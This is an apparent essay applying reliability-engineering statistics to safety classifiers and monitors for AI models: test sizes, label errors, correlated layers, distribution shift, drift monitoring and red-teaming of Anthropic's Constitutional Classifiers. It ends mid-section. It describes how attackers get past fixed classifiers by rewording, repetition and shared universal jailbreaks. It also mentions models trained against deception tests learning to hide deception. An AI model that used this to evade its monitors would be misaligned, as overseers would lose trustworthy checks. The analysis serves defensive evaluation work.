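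*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses car tyres to explain the difference between evident and hidden failures. A driver notices a flat tyre at once but may not notice a flat spare until an emergency. A riser valve that has seized open is also a hidden failure, and operators run proof tests to find it.

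The probability of failure on demand then depends on how often hidden failures arise and how long they last before a test reveals them. Let λ be the rate of dangerous hidden failures per hour, and τ the number of hours between tests. Just after a test, the valve works. After t hours, the chance that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt as long as λt is small. This chance rises in a nearly straight line from zero to λτ just before the next test, so its average is half the final value:

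average probability of failure on demand ≈ (1/τ) × ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

With one dangerous failure per million hours and one test a year (8,760 hours), the result is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044, which is in the SIL 2 band. This means the valve is out of action without anyone knowing for an average of 38 hours a year. Testing every six months would halve both figures.

Lundteigen and Rausand list the conditions for this formula in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian university NTNU. The failure rate must be constant, and each test must leave the valve as good as new. Repairs must be quick, or the process must stop during them. If a platform keeps running through a 14-day repair, the operator has to add λ × 336 hours, which is only 0.0003 here. The slides also show why the operator needs to pool results. A single component with two dangerous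 failures per million hours would pass about 56 yearly tests before failing one, but a group of 25 should have a failure about every two years.

The offshore riser valves in Goff's survey failed about 1.2% of their tests. If those failures arose at random moments between tests, the formula implies that the valves were out of action about half that often, or 0.6% of the time.

### Why a classifier does not fit the formula

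A valve can work at first and later seize, but software does not wear out. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli explained that a program's faults are there from the beginning, and its failures look random only because its inputs arrive at random. Likewise, a classifier with fixed settings will always score certain harmful requests below its threshold. Its probability of failure on demand is the share of harmful requests in real use that score below the threshold.

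The time since the last test therefore doesn't matter. According to the formula, testing monthly instead of yearly would cut the failure probability to a twelfth, but the classifier would still miss the same requests. Regular testing helps with a valve because someone repairs it when it fails, whereas retesting an unchanged classifier only gives a better estimate of its miss rate.

The formula does suit failures in the service around the classifier. An engineer might switch the classifier off for maintenance and forget to switch it back on, or an update might send some traffic past it. Suppose such a failure happens once in 10,000 hours on average. If the developer sends a harmful test request through the live service once a week, the average chance that the classifier is off or bypassed is 0.0084. With an hourly request, it is 0.00005. These tests take little effort, and a performance standard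 for a classifier should probably require them.

Engineers of physical equipment can also build in a margin. A beam that survives twice its working load will survive the working load. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that software usually has no such scale of increasing stress, because a particular combination of inputs can trigger a failure while similar inputs do not. The problem is worse in machine learning, where even small changes to an input can produce unexpected results. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe several sources of uncertainty in a neural network, including whether its training examples represent real use and how well it generalises from them. A classifier that blocks a request may let a slightly reworded version through, and only a sample of real requests can show how often that happens.

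### The zero-failure test

Suppose that a classifier misses a share p of harmful requests, and testers draw n harmful requests independently from the mix in real use. The chance that it catches the first is 1 − p, and the chance that it catches all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below a limit, the testers need n large enough that a classifier exactly at the limit would pass at most 5% of the time:

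(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that a classifier's miss rate is below 1% requires 299 harmful test cases without a miss. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995, and 0.01% requires 29,956. The number required is roughly three divided by the limit. The 95% means that the test would pass a classifier with a miss rate at or above the limit no more than one time in twenty. It does not mean that a particular classifier that passes has a 95% probability of being good enough.

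Testers can allow some misses, provided they decide how many before the test begins. For a limit of 1%, they need 473 cases if they allow one miss and 628 if they allow two. Allowing some misses also makes the test fairer to the developer. If the limit is 0.1%, a classifier with a true miss rate of 0.05% is twice as good as required, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without a miss. With 30,000 cases and up to 20 misses allowed, its chance of passing rises to about 92%, and a classifier at the limit still passes less than 5% of the time.

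Testers can easily invalidate these figures. If they write 100 harmful requests and rephrase each one 30 times, they have 3,000 cases. But if all versions of a request tend to succeed or fail together, the test provides little more evidence than 100 cases would, which is enough to show only that the miss rate is below about 3%. Retesting also undermines the results, as it did when operators retested the valves until they passed. A developer who keeps drawing new test sets for a classifier exactly at the limit has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

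A developer also cannot train the classifier on the cases it missed and then reuse them in the next test, since a pass might show only that the classifier had learned those cases. The MIRI essay raises a related concern about AI models themselves. If developers train a model to pass tests for deception, the model may learn to hide its deception from the tests.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. In the earlier example, half the alarms were real only if the classifier flagged no more than about 1 in 100,000 harmless conversations. Showing that a classifier meets this limit takes about 300,000 harmless conversations without a flag. A large service collects that many quickly, but 30,000 different harmful requests are much harder to find.

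### Errors in the labels

All these figures depend on people correctly deciding which requests are harmful. If 0.5% of the cases in the harmful test set are really harmless, a perfect classifier will let them through, and the testers will count about 15 misses in 3,000 cases. They will naturally check each apparent miss and remove the mislabeled cases from the count. This is reasonable, but it corrects only the labeling errors that made the classifier look worse.

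The more serious errors are harmful requests that the labellers mistook for harmless ones, because these never enter the harmful test set. Suppose the labellers overlook a share u of all harmful requests. If the classifier misses those requests too, its true miss rate is at least u, even if it catches every request in the test. If u is 0.5%, then even 30,000 test cases without a miss cannot rule out a miss rate of 0.5%. The classifier might catch some of the requests the labellers overlooked, but the test provides no evidence that it does. If it was trained on examples labelled by the same people, it may well have learned to overlook the same kinds of requests.

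To lower this floor, the developer can have experts write harmful requests, mix them into the material the labellers see, and count how many the labellers overlook. To show that they overlook less than 0.1%, the developer needs 2,995 such requests with none overlooked. This tests the labellers in the same way as the classifier, and the floor depends on how closely the experts' requests resemble real ones.

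Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, saw a similar shift in conventional software. Faster computers had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the method of judging each answer became more important than the number of tests. They recommend stating each claim with a confidence level that accounts for such doubts. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a guide to safety arguments for autonomous systems, also add doubt about assumptions to the doubt that remains after statistical analysis. If the remaining statistical doubt is 5% and there is a 10% chance that the labels are unsound, the safe course is to add the two and claim only 85% confidence.

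### The case against demonstrating very low failure rates

The 1993 articles considered a stricter limit, under which certain critical systems in civil aircraft had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics to work out what a tester may conclude after watching a program run without failure. In this approach, the tester states a belief as probabilities (the prior) and updates it as evidence comes in. If the tester starts with no information about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without failure, the probability of another t hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so 1,000 hours without failure give only even odds of another 1,000. Even odds of a billion hours without failure require a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years.

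A strong prior could make up for missing tests, but it would have to supply nearly all of the confidence. In the article's example, an assessor wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. The assessor must essentially believe in those odds before the test begins.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion by calculating the expected test time. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight fails on average once every 10 billion hours. Even testing 10,000 copies at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

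Another option is to find and fix faults and project how fast the software improves. Returns diminish because frequent faults appear early and the remaining ones are rare. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose estimated average time to failure was about 289 units after 6,380 units of testing. Nearly twelve times as much testing raised the estimate less than fourfold, to 1,054. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from six programs and calculated that testers would need 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program, to find the last fault before the program reached the aviation target. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a fix may introduce a new fault. Similarly, a classifier retrained on its misses may begin to miss requests that it used to catch.

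A good development process is weaker evidence than it seems. If a method has produced n successes in n attempts, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, that is about 92%, and the figure holds only if the new project is like the old ones. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini were astonished that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree what reliability follows from using the practices it recommends for each safety integrity level (SIL). *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of the standard highly recommends statistical testing when validating SIL 4 software, even though another part states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

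Butler and Finelli allow an exception to their argument for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the aviation target falls from more than a million years to 16 days. Classifiers have some of this advantage. At a tenth of a second each, 29,956 cases take 50 minutes, and even a miss-rate limit of 1 in 100,000 needs only about eight hours of computing. But that limit also needs 300,000 independent harmful requests, each with a label that the testers can trust, and Butler and Finelli caution that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it. The 1993 argument therefore holds for classifiers at very low miss rates, but the shortage is of good test cases rather than time.

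Littlewood and Strigini later objected to readers who took their article to mean that nobody can ever demonstrate a failure probability below, say, 1 in 10,000. They had meant to show how much evidence each claim needs. The limit on what can be demonstrated depends on the system, and a shutdown program of a few lines may allow much stronger claims than air traffic control software.

### Starting from a cautious belief

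Conservative Bayesian inference partly answers the 1993 argument. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the assessor must assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and critics can dispute each one. In the conservative version, the assessor commits to only one or two statements, such as being 90% sure that the miss rate is at most 0.01%. The calculation considers every prior consistent with those statements and uses the least favourable result.

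Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before the test, that the miss rate is no higher than some low value ε. The claim to establish is that it is no higher than a larger value b. The least favourable prior puts the good classifiers exactly at ε, where they are least likely to pass, and all the others just above b, where they have the best chance of passing by luck. After n cases without a miss, confidence in the claim is at least

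θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

If b is 0.1% and ε is 0.01%, an assessor who starts 90% sure needs about 830 cases without a miss to reach 95%. That is almost three-quarters fewer than the 2,995 needed in the ordinary zero-failure test. An assessor who starts 50% sure needs about 3,270 and one who starts 10% sure needs about 5,700, so a weak belief does not reduce testing. The reduction from a well-founded belief is useful when b is 0.1%, but if b were one in a billion, an assessor who starts 90% sure would still need over 800 million cases.

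The method can raise an assessor's confidence only in a weaker claim than the one they started with. If the assessor starts out 90% confident in a bound of 0.01% and wants to claim that same bound, the least favourable prior puts the bad classifiers only just above 0.01%. These pass the test almost as often as the good ones, so confidence stays at 90% however long the test runs.

The cases must still be independent and come from the mix in real use, the labels must be right, and nobody may change the classifier during the test. The assessor must also state the belief before seeing the results and be able to justify it. For some conventional programs, the belief can be a probability that the program has no faults, which Littlewood and Strigini call the probability of perfection. That belief isn't credible for a classifier, which gets some cases wrong even when it works as designed. The developer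 could instead justify the belief with the record of earlier classifiers. By the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule, being 90% sure takes eight earlier classifiers that all met the 0.01% limit, and showing this would have taken about 30,000 cases for each one. I expect few developers to have such a record.

### Two layers

Since nobody can demonstrate a very low failure rate for complex software, Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing systems that don't depend on the software having one. They cite UK nuclear guidelines under which no one could assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to add a separate safety system.

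Layering classifiers can greatly reduce the testing required, but only if testers assume that the classifiers' misses are independent. Under that assumption, two classifiers that each miss 1% of harmful requests would both miss 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. Testers could then establish each layer's 1% miss rate with 299 cases instead of testing the pair with 29,956.

Now suppose that a tenth of each classifier's misses have a cause that defeats both, such as a language that neither learned well. Both classifiers then miss the same 0.1% of harmful requests. Each also misses another 0.9% independently, and these misses coincide on only about 0.008% of harmful requests. The pair therefore misses about 0.108%, more than ten times the figure for independent layers. A third classifier with the same weakness would catch most of the 0.008% but none of the 0.1%.

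Engineers call this calculation the beta-factor model, in which β is the share of failures with a common cause. Lundteigen and Rausand apply it to a system of three sensors, of which two must work. Each sensor has one dangerous failure per million hours and is tested yearly, and β is 10%. Common causes then account for about 87% of the system's failure probability. Improving the individual sensors without addressing the common causes would do little to reduce that probability.

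The layers also have to be arranged so that either can block a request on its own. In the two-stage design of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a harmful request is blocked only if both the probe and the larger classifier flag it. If each independently missed 1% of harmful requests, about 2% would get through, more than either layer would miss alone. A performance standard should therefore set its limit on the combined system.

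### Why independent teams make the same mistakes

Programs can have correlated failures even when the teams that wrote them never communicated. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Other researchers confirmed the result.

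Versions of a program written by separate teams can fail on the same inputs because people make similar errors. Littlewood and Strigini give a subtler reason, which applies even when the teams have nothing in common. Some inputs are harder than others, and an input that makes one version fail is more likely to be hard, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are easy, and each of two classifiers misses 0.1% of them. The other 10% are hard, perhaps because they use obscure technical language, and each classifier misses 9.1% of those. Each classifier then misses 1% of all requests. If their misses are independent within each group, both classifiers miss 0.0001% of the easy requests and about 0.83% of the hard ones, which comes to 0.083% of all requests. This is about eight times the 0.01%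 obtained by multiplying the overall rates.

If two classifiers are equally likely to miss any given request, the rate at which both miss is the square of their average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across requests. The same effect occurs with two valves tested on the same schedule. Both are most likely to have failed near the end of the test interval, so the chance that both have failed averages (λτ)²/3, a third more than the square of each valve's average chance, λτ/2.

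Combining two classifiers that use different methods can help. If the requests that are hard for one are easy for the other, they can miss the same request even less often than if their misses were independent. A list of banned chemical names and a language model that judges a user's intentions might complement each other this way, though an obscure request could still get past both. *Modelling software design diversity*, a research review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, finds clear evidence that diverse software versions are somewhat more reliable together than a single version, but verifying that a safeguard meets a performance standard requires knowing the size of that gain.

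### Measuring the dependence

To find out how often two classifiers miss the same requests, the developer has to run both on the same harmful requests and record every result, including what the second would have done with requests the first blocked. Suppose that out of 10,000 requests, each classifier misses 100 and both miss 10. If the misses were independent, we would expect only about one shared miss. The second classifier misses about 10% of the requests that get past the first, although with only 100 such requests, the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 18%.

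Proving that the layers are nearly independent takes much more testing. For the pair's miss rate to be below 0.01%, the second classifier must miss no more than 1% of the harmful requests that get past the first. To show this, the developer needs 299 such requests, all caught by the second classifier. The first classifier lets through only one harmful request in a hundred, so the test requires about 29,900 harmful requests, practically the same number as testing the pair as a single system. Red-teamers could collect the 299 much faster by searching for requests that get past the first classifier, but these might not resemble the ones that get past it in ordinary use.

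Butler and Finelli show how testers can underestimate a system's failure rate if they rely on not having seen a shared failure. In their example, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, and shared failures occur once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably reveal no shared failure. Testers who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate of 3 in 10 billion per hour for a three-version system, when the true rate is more than 300 times higher.

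Detecting dependence between two classifiers takes comparatively little testing. Suppose a second classifier with a 1% miss rate is tested on 100 requests that the first one missed. If the two were independent, the chance that the second would miss five or more of those requests would be less than 1%. A developer who finds five shared misses can therefore drop the assumption of independence after an afternoon's test. Finding none would show only that the second classifier probably misses less than 3% of what gets past the first.

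## What a test result is worth when conditions change

The test sizes so far assume that people keep sending the same mix of requests as in the test. If the requests change, the kind of change determines how much of the test result still holds.

### Mix, rate and meaning

Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of inputs changes but any given input keeps its label. They call it label shift when the harmful share of traffic changes but harmful and harmless requests each look the same as before. When the meaning of harm changes, so that the same request gets a new label, the change is often called concept shift.

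A change in the rate of harmful cases affects a test result the least. Recall depends only on the harmful cases and the false-positive rate only on the harmless ones, so neither changes. The share of alarms that are real does change. In the earlier example with 10 million conversations and 95% recall, fewer than 1 in 100 alarms were real. If harmful conversations became ten times as common, about 1 in 11 would be real.

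A safeguard's recall can change because the mix of requests changes or because different requests count as harmful. The second kind of change is harder to notice. Suppose someone publishes a way to misuse a laboratory technique that used to be harmless. Questions about the technique read exactly as they did before, so no statistic computed from unlabelled traffic will reveal the problem. Experts have to relabel the old test set before it can be used to measure recall again.

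Real changes often combine several kinds of shift. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) give the example of medical diagnosis, where an epidemic makes a disease more common while mutations and vaccines change its symptoms. They argue that the kind of shift matters less than whether it is harmful, meaning that it raises the error rate by more than a stated tolerance.

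### A new kind of request

Suppose that a classifier has a certified miss rate of 2% and the performance standard allows 5%. A new kind of harmful request then appears, and the classifier misses 40% of it. If this kind makes up a share q of harmful traffic, the overall miss rate is

0.02(1 − q) + 0.40q = 0.02 + 0.38q

The miss rate passes 5% when q, the share of new requests, reaches 0.03/0.38, or about 8%. When the share is 20%, the miss rate is 9.6%. Repeating the original test would still give 2%, because the test set contains none of the new requests.

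One remedy is to set a separate limit for each kind of request. If the classifier misses at most 5% of every kind, it misses at most 5% of any mixture of them. *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control* (2024) gives this type of guarantee for named groups, which may overlap. Separate limits require more test cases. Showing with 95% confidence that one miss rate is below 5% takes 59 cases without a miss. For ten kinds, 95% confidence that all ten limits hold takes 104 cases of each kind without a miss, or 1,040 in total. The guarantee doesn't cover kinds of request that nobody has named.

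### A bound that holds for any shift

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of inputs. The harmful requests that a classifier misses are one such set. Its probability therefore cannot rise by more than the total variation distance between the old harmful traffic and the new:

new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + total variation distance

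This bound holds for any change in the mix, and *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves a version with an extra term for changed labels. In the example, the distance equals the share of the new kind of request. When that share is 8%, the bound is 10% but the true miss rate is 5%. The bound is higher because it has to allow for a classifier that misses every request of the new kind.

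The distance between the old and new traffic distributions is rarely useful. Ben-David and colleagues point out that no one can estimate it accurately from a finite sample without assumptions about the distributions. It also includes changes that don't affect the classifier's performance. If 30% of this month's harmful requests mention an event that happened last week, the distance from last month's traffic is at least 30%, even if the classifier catches these requests as easily as the old ones. The distance would have to be below 0.1% to support a limit of 0.1%.

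Ben-David and colleagues replace the distance with one that counts only differences a given type of classifier could detect. Testers can estimate this distance from unlabelled requests, but for a linear classifier with about a thousand inputs, reducing the sampling error in the paper's bound to one percentage point takes roughly 7.5 billion requests from each period. The bound also includes the lowest combined error that any one classifier of that type can achieve across both periods, which nobody can know without labels from the new period.

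### Reweighting the old test

If testers know how the mix of requests has changed, they can correct for it with importance weighting. Each test request gets a weight equal to its kind's share of requests in use divided by that kind's share in the test. Suppose 10 of 1,000 harmful test requests belong to the new kind, and this kind grows from 1% of harmful traffic to 8%. Each of the ten gets a weight of 8, and each of the others gets 0.93. The weighted share of misses then estimates the miss rate in use.

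The correction makes the result less precise, because a few heavily weighted cases now dominate it. A common measure of the remaining precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative.

| Share of the new kind in use | Weight of each new case | Weight of each other case | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (as in the test) | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
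| 8% | 8 | 0.93 | 669 |
| 20% | 20 | 0.81 | 215 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.51 | 40 |

Even 669 overstates the evidence, since everything known about the new kind comes from ten requests. If the classifier misses 40% of requests of the new kind on average, there is still a 5% chance that it misses at most one of the ten. The weighted estimate would then be at most about 2.6%, well within the standard, even though the classifier actually fails it. Capping the largest weights makes the estimate steadier but introduces bias, as *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes. Weighting cannot correct the estimate if the test contained no requests of the new kind.

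Testers seldom know the weights either. They usually estimate them by training a model to tell old requests from new ones. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tried this on the internal representations of four safety classifiers. For three of them, the model separated old from new perfectly, which drove every weight to the minimum allowed. The correction then had no effect, with no warning that it had failed. Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions helped for one type of shift, but Leong did not test it on the others.

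*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) describes pairs of learning problems that look identical in the available data, although reweighting greatly improves the result in one and badly damages it in the other. A developer who has only old labels and new unlabelled requests cannot tell which case applies, and better estimation cannot remove this limit.

### Planning for the worst nearby mix

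Distributionally robust methods don't need exact weights. The tester sets a limit on how far the mix of requests may shift and calculates the worst miss rate within that limit. A simple version assumes that no request becomes more than B times as common among harmful requests as it was in the test, so the miss rate rises at most B-fold. If any kind of request may become ten times as common, a classifier's miss rate under test conditions must be below 0.5% to stay under 5% after the shift. Showing this takes 598 test cases without a miss, instead of the 59 that would be enough if the mix stayed the same.

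Other versions measure the range differently. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) uses the Hellinger distance, another measure of how much two distributions differ, and needs no access to the inside of the model. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) uses the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far the inputs have to move. This works well for gradual changes in an image's colours but is less natural for text, because a small edit can turn a harmless request into a harmful one. In every version, someone has to choose the range without being able to work it out from the old test data.

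The bounds can also be too cautious to use. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, studied systems that must answer a minimum share of questions while keeping wrong answers below a limit. They tested several methods in 1,024 artificial settings. A procedure given the exact weights certified 583 of them, one that had to estimate the weights certified 8, and a distributionally robust method certified none. All 591 certificates held. One of the methods without a full guarantee broke its limits in 662 settings. When Liu and colleagues moved from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, their procedure issued no certificate, which is awkward for an operator but more useful than a false certificate.

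### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a way to set a threshold so that the expected error stays below a target. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, prove that it works for any model, however poor, if the errors can only fall as the setting becomes more cautious. For a classifier, the developer scores n labelled harmful requests and picks the highest threshold at which

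(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

The added 1 conservatively counts the next request as a miss. With 999 requests and a target of 2%, the threshold may let through at most 19 of them.

The proof requires exchangeability, which means that the old requests and the next one are equally likely to appear in any order. The next request's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 scores. The classifier misses the request only if its score is among the lowest 20, which has a 2% chance of happening. If the next request comes from a different mix, the ranks are no longer equally likely and the argument fails.

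The guarantee also holds only on average over all the sets of 999 requests that the developer might have drawn, as *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) notes about its own use of the method. In this example, nearly half of those sets would produce a threshold with a true miss rate above 2%, and a few would produce one with a rate near 3%. A performance standard normally requires confidence in the particular classifier in use, which the zero-failure test provides but this average does not.

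In one demonstration, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 10% on the share of each gut polyp that an image model misses. The average share missed over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%. Random splitting makes the two halves exchangeable by construction, so this result confirms the theorem but doesn't test how well the method works on images from another hospital.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tests transfers between datasets, using language models that extract data or answer questions. Conformal risk control missed its target in 14 of 16 transfers. A variant that keeps adjusting the threshold did no better on these transfers, though it helped a lot when conditions changed gradually. In every transfer, the average error on the new data was above the target, so a system could meet the target only by declining to answer at least (μ − α)/(1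 − α) of cases, where μ is the average error and α the target. With an average error of 24% and a target of 10%, that is 15.6% of cases, even with a perfect ranking of which answers to trust. Checking μ on a fresh labelled sample is therefore a sensible first step after any shift.

### Watching the error rate in use

A developer can measure the error rate as conditions change instead of predicting how a shift will affect it. An ordinary statistical test allows a 5% chance of a false alarm if the data are checked once, but a developer who checks every week will eventually get an alarm even if nothing has changed.

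Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence bounds that hold simultaneously at all times. Their monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound on the error rate in use exceeds the upper bound from the original test by more than a set tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, such as 5%, however often anyone checks, even if the mix keeps drifting.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar monitor from a series of bets. Suppose the limit on the miss rate is 5%. The monitor starts with a stake of 1. Each miss multiplies the stake by 1.95, and each catch multiplies it by 0.95. At a miss rate of exactly 5%, the stake stays the same on average (0.05 × 1.95 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 1), so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the true miss rate is 20%, the stake reaches 20 after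 roughly 32 labelled harmful requests, and at 10% after roughly 145. At 6%, the stake would shrink in the long run. A monitor with much smaller bets could detect the breach, but it would need around 3,000 requests.

A long record of good performance can delay the detection of a decline. When conditions drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas track the average error since the start. If a classifier misses 2% of its first 10,000 harmful requests and 10% afterwards, that average passes 5% only after another 6,000 requests. They therefore also describe starting a fresh test at every point in time, so that older results do not mask a recent change.

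All of this depends on fresh labels, which are the bottleneck for a classifier. Reviewing the requests it flagged reveals false alarms but no misses, so reviewers also have to read requests that it let through. If 1 conversation in 100,000 is harmful, they must read about 14.5 million random conversations to find 145 harmful ones. At five minutes each, that takes 1.2 million hours. Reviewers could concentrate on conversations that score just below the threshold, but they would then miss the harmful ones that the classifier scored lowest.

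In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce the labelling needed by having another model label most cases and using a small set of true labels to correct its bias. Their limit on false alarms holds even if the labelling model is inaccurate. They also explain that monitoring without true labels is unreliable because it relies on assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to validate. Their method would suit the false-positive rate, because harmless requests are plentiful. It would be less suited to misses, because only about one in a hundred random samples of 1,000 conversations would contain a harmful one, so there would usually be no harmful cases with which to correct the bias.

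A developer can also monitor the classifier's scores without any labels. Leong compared recent scores with a fixed reference sample and detected 86.8% of artificial shifts, after an average of about 40 requests. The shifted streams consisted mostly of harmful prompts and the reference of harmless ones, a far bigger change than a new kind of request appearing within the tiny fraction of traffic that is harmful. Leong notes that the experiment measured changes in scores, not losses of accuracy. The monitor would miss a harmful request that scores like a harmless one. On more varied traffic, the false alarm rate rose 5.4-fold unless the monitor was recalibrated.

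### When to test again

Since continuous monitoring of misses is so expensive, most developers will probably rely on periodic tests. A simple drift model shows how to set the interval. Let L be the limit in the standard, U the upper confidence bound from the last test, g the fastest plausible rise in the miss rate per month, and r the number of months needed to fix a problem. The next test is due after

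(L − U)/g − r months

Suppose the classifier missed 20 of 1,000 harmful requests, which puts the upper bound on its miss rate at about 2.9%, and the standard allows 5%. If the new kind of request from the earlier example grows as a share of harmful traffic by one percentage point a month, the miss rate rises by 0.38 points a month. With a month for repairs, the next test is due after about 4.5 months. If the new kind spreads twice as fast, the interval is 1.8 months. If the miss rate could rise by 2.1 points, the whole margin, in one month, the formula gives zero, and the developer needs a better classifier or quicker repairs rather than more frequent tests.

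The weak point is the estimate of g. It comes from a series of recorded miss rates, just as the valve's estimate came from its closing times, but a slow rise over the past year does little to predict a sudden jump. A standard should therefore also require a new test after certain events, such as a new model version or a launch in another language.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) build a response time into their argument for a hypothetical AI assistant. The developer keeps testing after release and must show that risk will stay below a threshold for the next month, the time it allows itself to make corrections. The paper describes the month as an arbitrary placeholder. To cover a sudden jump in risk, the developer must also bound the harm that could emerge in that month if the safeguards stopped working altogether.

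### When attackers choose the requests

All the methods above treat requests as draws from some distribution, perhaps a changing one. But an attacker chooses requests, and will prefer those that get through. Someone who finds a request that a fixed classifier misses can reuse it, and the classifier will miss it every time, whatever its average miss rate.

Repetition alone can turn a small miss rate into a high chance of at least one success. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. With a miss rate of 0.1%, the chance reaches 63% after 1,000 attempts.

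Real attempts are not independent. Repeating an identical request achieves nothing against a fixed classifier, while an attacker who learns from each refusal succeeds more often than the formula predicts. The chance of success also depends on how the service responds to an alarm. If it closes an account after five blocked requests, the chance of a success on that account is about 5%, and the attacker needs about 20 accounts to reach the same 63%. A performance standard therefore measures real protection better if it covers account closures as well as the miss rate. One success may also be of little use to the attacker, because a dangerous project usually requires answers to many questions.

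Some guarantees allow for an adversary. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend conformal risk control to attackers who can alter an input within a stated range, by calibrating on the worst version of each case. The guarantee holds if the developer can compute the worst version and the attacker stays within the range. With text, nobody can list every way to reword a request, and an attacker has no reason to stay within the range.

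### Measuring effort instead

Clymer and colleagues propose measuring how much work it takes to defeat a safeguard. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and red-teamers try to get useful answers to them. Each red-teamer's result is a curve showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given time. Testers grade an answer from 0 to 1 by how helpful it is compared with one from the unprotected model. They assess account closures separately and add the time it would take to get a new account.

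A second model then uses effort to estimate risk. It combines the time an attacker would need with a distribution of the time people would be willing to spend, both estimated partly from expert surveys. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks. If safeguards add more work than most of them would accept, fewer attempts succeed and the expected harm falls.

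This reflects a safeguard's purpose better than an average miss rate does, but it rests on more assumptions. The red team must be at least as skilled and motivated as the attackers, the requests must represent what attackers need, and the model must behave the same way in the test as in use. Expert estimates of how long an attacker will persist are also very hard to check.

If successful attacks arrive at a constant rate and red-teamers spend 3,000 hours without one, testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours. But the rate is unlikely to stay constant, because once one person finds and shares a successful attack, the effort for everyone else may fall from months to minutes. In the example safety case, the developer therefore pays for reports of successful attacks and buys them on black markets if the price drops to what a novice could afford. A falling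 price would be a warning that the last measurement of effort is out of date.

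## Controlled tests of AI classifiers and monitors

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has tested its Constitutional Classifiers with paid red-teamers, automated attacks and a public challenge. The classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every harmful question in a field. Anthropic's researchers worry less about a single leaked answer because a person without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions to build such a weapon.

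### Training from a list of rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids helping to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests of each kind and answers to them. Software then makes variants of these examples by translating them, rewording them or recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model generates new attacks, and contractors supply harmless conversations.

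The input classifier reads the whole request. The output classifier scores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word), estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful. Once a score crosses the threshold, the service stops the answer permanently, even if later scores would have been low. The researchers therefore gradually shift the training towards the highest score so far.

Developers can adapt the classifiers to a new hazard by editing the list. But if its writers overlooked a kind of harmful request, neither the training data nor any test generated from the list will contain it.

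### Red-teaming the prototype

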